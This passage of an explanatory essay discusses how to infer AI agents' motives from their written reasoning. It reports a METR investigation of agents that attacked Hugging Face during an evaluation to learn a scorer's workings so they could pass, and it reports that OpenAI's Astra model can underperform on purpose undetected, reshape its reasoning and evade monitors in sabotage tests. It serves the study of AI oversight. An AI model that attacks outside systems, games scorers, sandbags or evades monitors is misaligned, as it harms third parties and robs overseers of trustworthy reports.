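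An agent can also pursue an objective without writing it down. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) analyses 946 plans that language models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final goal in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Overall, the models gained an average of 5.19 territories on turns when the plan mentioned the goal, and 4.08 on other turns. This doesn't show that stating the goal improved play, because the difference could reflect which model was playing or the stage of the game. Most of the plans that mention the goal probably came from Gemini, which also mentioned it more often once it held more territory.

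### Inferring a motive from written records

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to infer a motive after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The attack could have had at least two purposes: to get the answers to the agents' tasks, or to learn how an automatic scorer would grade them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

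They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. One reason for the conclusion is that many agents were already very confident their tasks were impossible, so searching for legitimate solutions would have made little sense to them. A list of their actions wouldn't have included that belief.

In this long-horizon account, the agents sought access to learn about the scorer, and they wanted that knowledge so they could get a passing score. According to METR, individual agents also took part because they believed the shared research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. The motive behind a joint project may therefore differ from an individual agent's reason for joining it.

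The investigators express limited confidence in their understanding of the incident, and less than they would have with a simpler one that people could examine by hand. There was far too much text for them to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it. These agents made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record they were analysing, which METR warns could have made that agent's reasoning look better than it was. METR also couldn't rule out that the AI agents doing the analysis had deliberately deceived it.

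The investigators also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents. With access, they could have told new copies exactly how the scorer worked and seen whether the copies lost interest in Hugging Face. Without such an experiment, the conclusion depends on how well the agents' writing reflected their reasons. The investigators noticed that the agents seemed uninterested in manipulating their own reasoning, which makes that reasoning somewhat better evidence. But it can still omit an influence even when the agent isn't trying to hide it.

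### When written reasoning becomes less informative

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which most of the other agents in METR's investigation used. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card, which defines monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because reasoning can omit some influences and still reveal misbehaviour. Reasoning can also contain nothing incriminating because the model did nothing wrong.

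OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better able to control its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, citing the system card, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for this control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes the model card as calling the fall in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks.

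OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text, and Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The results are therefore clearer evidence of Astra's abilities than of its usual behavior. But if a model can shape its reasoning on request, its written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

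Some of the computation may also never appear as text. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several AI safety experts object to Astra's use of looped Transformers. These run the same layers several times before producing each piece of text, much as the Sokoban network does before each move. The experts are less concerned about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps. To explain such a model, researchers would have to rely on changing its environment and examining its activations, including with language models trained to read them.
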